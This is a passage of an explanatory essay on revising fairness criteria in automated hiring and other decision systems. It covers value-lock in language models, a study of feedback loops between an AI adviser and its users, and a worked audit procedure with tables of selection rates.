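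**A newly recognised group or wrong** is the hardest to anticipate, because an audit measures only what its designers thought to include. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that tests of language models usually start from categories that US law protects, such as race and gender, and can miss people who face discrimination on other grounds or in other cultures. Sometimes the wrong itself has no name. Many women in the United States treated sexual harassment as a private misfortune before women there compared their experiences and named it.

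Real changes often mix these kinds. Doctors dropped the kidney multiplier partly because the evidence about muscle mass was weak (a matter of fact) and partly because they objected to race in a medical formula (a matter of ranking). It helps to ask supporters of a change whether they would still want it if the facts had turned out the other way. If they would, more data will not settle the dispute, and whoever decides should defend the decision as a choice between principles.

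### How trained systems preserve old standards

A decision system learns from judgements that people made under earlier standards. Suppose an employer's managers used to give poor ratings to people who had taken time off to raise children, and the employer ended this practice two years ago. If its tool learns from the last ten years of ratings, with the same number of records from each year, 80% of the records date from the old practice. Five years later, the figure will be 30%. The old records could take longer to lose their influence, because a tool that rejects people with career breaks leaves the employer with few new ratings of them.

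Bender and colleagues call a similar problem in language models "value-lock". Social movements change the words people use and the connections they draw between events, but a model trained on older text still reflects the earlier ones. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner and updated articles about earlier incidents. A model trained before those edits would have learned a different account of the same events. Even newer text may leave out movements that get little media attention.

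In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain big models often enough to keep up. That now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI, for example, released three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo within about a year. But Bender and colleagues also point out that updating a model helps only if the new data capture the change and developers can check that the model learned it.

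Updating may not be enough if the model has already influenced the people it learns from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies this loop in a mathematical model where a group of people try to estimate a quantity. Each person gathers evidence and also consults the same AI adviser, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the adviser's answers as independent evidence, so they unknowingly count their own beliefs more than once.

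N is the number of people plus the adviser. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which a belief's weight changes each time it passes from the adviser through all the people and back. If the factor is 0.9, a belief with a weight of 1 returns with 0.9 and then 0.81, so new evidence can eventually correct it. If the factor is 1.1, the belief grows stronger on every trip, and early mistakes overwhelm whatever people observe later. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 push the factor above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

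The model shows that a loop can trap a group, but not that real groups are trapped. If the weights stayed fixed, a million users would get stuck even with very little trust, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking would also weaken the loop. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is reasonable for a disputed fact but controversial for a ranking of principles.

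Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model in place of people. Each copy started with an opinion on a political topic from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the copies moved towards the same view, close to one end of the scale. But the researchers had instructed them to consult the authority and gave them no new evidence, so their agreement is not surprising.

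The third test used 837,989 real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, the results on all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

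Qiu and colleagues accept that something else could have changed around the time of the updates. People who write about a narrower range of topics also haven't necessarily adopted the same moral views. The study is early evidence of a loop between models and their users, but weak evidence that the loop locks in a moral standard. The case against hiring tools is stronger because it depends only on old ratings in the training data, not on such a loop.

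People preserve old standards too. Inglehart believes that most people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a human recruiter's standards may be no more up to date than the software's. An old standard may also be better than the one that replaces it, in which case preserving it is an advantage, though an accidental one.

### Systems that would update themselves

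Some researchers want to design software that adapts to moral change. *ProgressGym* (2024) tests whether training methods can follow changing values, predict the next change and manage the influence that people and AI have on each other. It uses nine centuries of text and 18 language models based on different historical periods. In *Dynamic Fairness* (2026), Stillwell proposes systems that keep adapting as a society's understanding of justice develops, but acknowledges serious risks. So far the proposal rests on theory and artificial examples.

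Following values and improving them are different tasks. A system that had tracked public opinion in the past would have reproduced its prejudices as well as its reforms. Designers who build a system to predict the next change from earlier ones have to assume that the trend will continue and that it is good. Support for same-sex marriage among US Republicans rose for years and then fell, so even the first assumption can be wrong.

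*On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) illustrates a more modest idea with an imaginary online supermarket that begins with equal access for all shoppers. During a pandemic, it gives elderly people priority from 10 am to 1 pm and limits everyone to 20 items. The government then demands that health-related items be sold without restriction. For each rule, the developers record who asked for it, what the system must do and which resources are involved. They keep the original rule because it still covers cases the new ones don't.

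The paper also proposes that software adjust such rules automatically. That could work when stock runs low, since the supermarket can decide in advance what should happen, but it is a poor way to handle a disagreement about what people owe one another. The record-keeping would be useful in either case.

### A procedure for revising a criterion

Birhane and Cummins recommend partly open definitions but do not say which parts should be open or who may change them. An organisation can settle this in four steps:

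1. Record the reason for each part of the criterion.
2. Mark the parts that nobody in the organisation may change.
3. Name who may revise the other parts, and on what grounds.
4. Keep the old measure running beside the new one.

The employer in the worked example might write the following record at a time when it still distrusts its managers' ratings:

| Part | Rule | Reason | What would reopen it |
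|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Compare selection rates for each job | Managers underrate group B, so error rates based on their ratings are unreliable | A reliable work sample |
| Groups | Compare A with B | Earlier ratings treated these groups differently | Evidence or a complaint that another group does worse |
| Permitted gap | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 | Federal guidelines use this figure | A change in the guidelines |
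| Cutoff | The same for everyone | Title VII bans separate cutoffs by race or sex | Only a change in the law |

The cutoff rule is fixed, but who may revise the rest should depend on the kind of change. An auditor can propose a correction based on new facts, and other specialists can check it. A new ranking of principles needs approval from the organisation's leaders, with published reasons and a hearing for the people affected. For a newly recognised group, a credible complaint should be enough to start measuring, because adding a comparison takes little work and doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could object to the city's model but not stop it. Giving such a council the power to order a measurement would be a modest improvement.

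When the EEOC votes to drop the four-fifths rule, the employer loses its reason for choosing 0.8. It might keep the figure because private lawsuits are still possible and it wants to compare results across years, but it would have to add those new reasons to the record.

An applicant then complains that the tool rejects older people. Of the employer's 2,000 applicants, 1,600 are under 50 and 400 are 50 or over. The tool selected 880 of the younger applicants (55%) and 120 of the older ones (30%), an impact ratio of 0.55. The tables for A and B still match exactly, since the tool selected 500 people from each. The employer could not have found the age gap with its old criterion, and now has to investigate whether the cause is related to the job.

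Later, group B's base rate falls to 30%, as in the earlier example of a new company hiring many of its suitable members. The employer has also introduced a work sample that it trusts, and wants to switch from selection rates to equalized odds. It reports both:

| | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old measure: selection rate | 50% | 38% | Fails, with a ratio of 0.76 |
| New measure: true positive rate | 80% | 80% | Passes |
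| New measure: false positive rate | 20% | 20% | Passes |

Readers of the report can see that the tool passes because the criterion changed, not because the tool improved. The change may still be justified, since the employer recorded at the start that it would reconsider the measure if a reliable work sample became available. The employer should keep reporting the old measure for at least two more audits and calculate the new one for earlier years where it has the data.

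### Convenience, backsliding and legal uncertainty

An organisation that fails its own criterion has a motive to decide that the criterion is out of date. Reporting both measures exposes a self-serving change but doesn't prevent it. The employer could add a rule that a new criterion never cancels a failure under the old one, so the employer would still have to explain the ratio of 0.76. Someone who is not responsible for hiring results should approve the switch. These safeguards are weak if the organisation controls the whole process and publishes nothing, which is another reason to give outsiders access.

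Revision can also replace a good standard with a worse one. Making it harder to remove a protection than to add one would help, but people may disagree about which changes remove a protection. When Congress banned score adjustments by race, Black and Hispanic applicants lost a protection, but Gottfredson thought the ban protected everyone from unequal treatment. A rule that protections can never shrink would also preserve mistakes. A more flexible safeguard is to state what each revision should achieve and set a date to check whether it has. For instance, a hospital that adopts the new kidney equation could predict how waiting times and drug doses will change, and reconsider if the results are worse than expected.

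Frequent revision would make it hard for employers to plan and for applicants to know their rights. A new criterion should therefore take effect on an announced date and apply to decisions made after that date. The European court gave insurers about 21 months to change their prices. Whether to repair earlier harm is a separate decision, as it was when the US transplant network restored patients' lost waiting time.

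A US employer that changes its fairness criterion midway through a hiring round, knowing which applicants would gain, risks a claim like the one in *Ricci*. Changing it between rounds, before anyone has applied, is safer.
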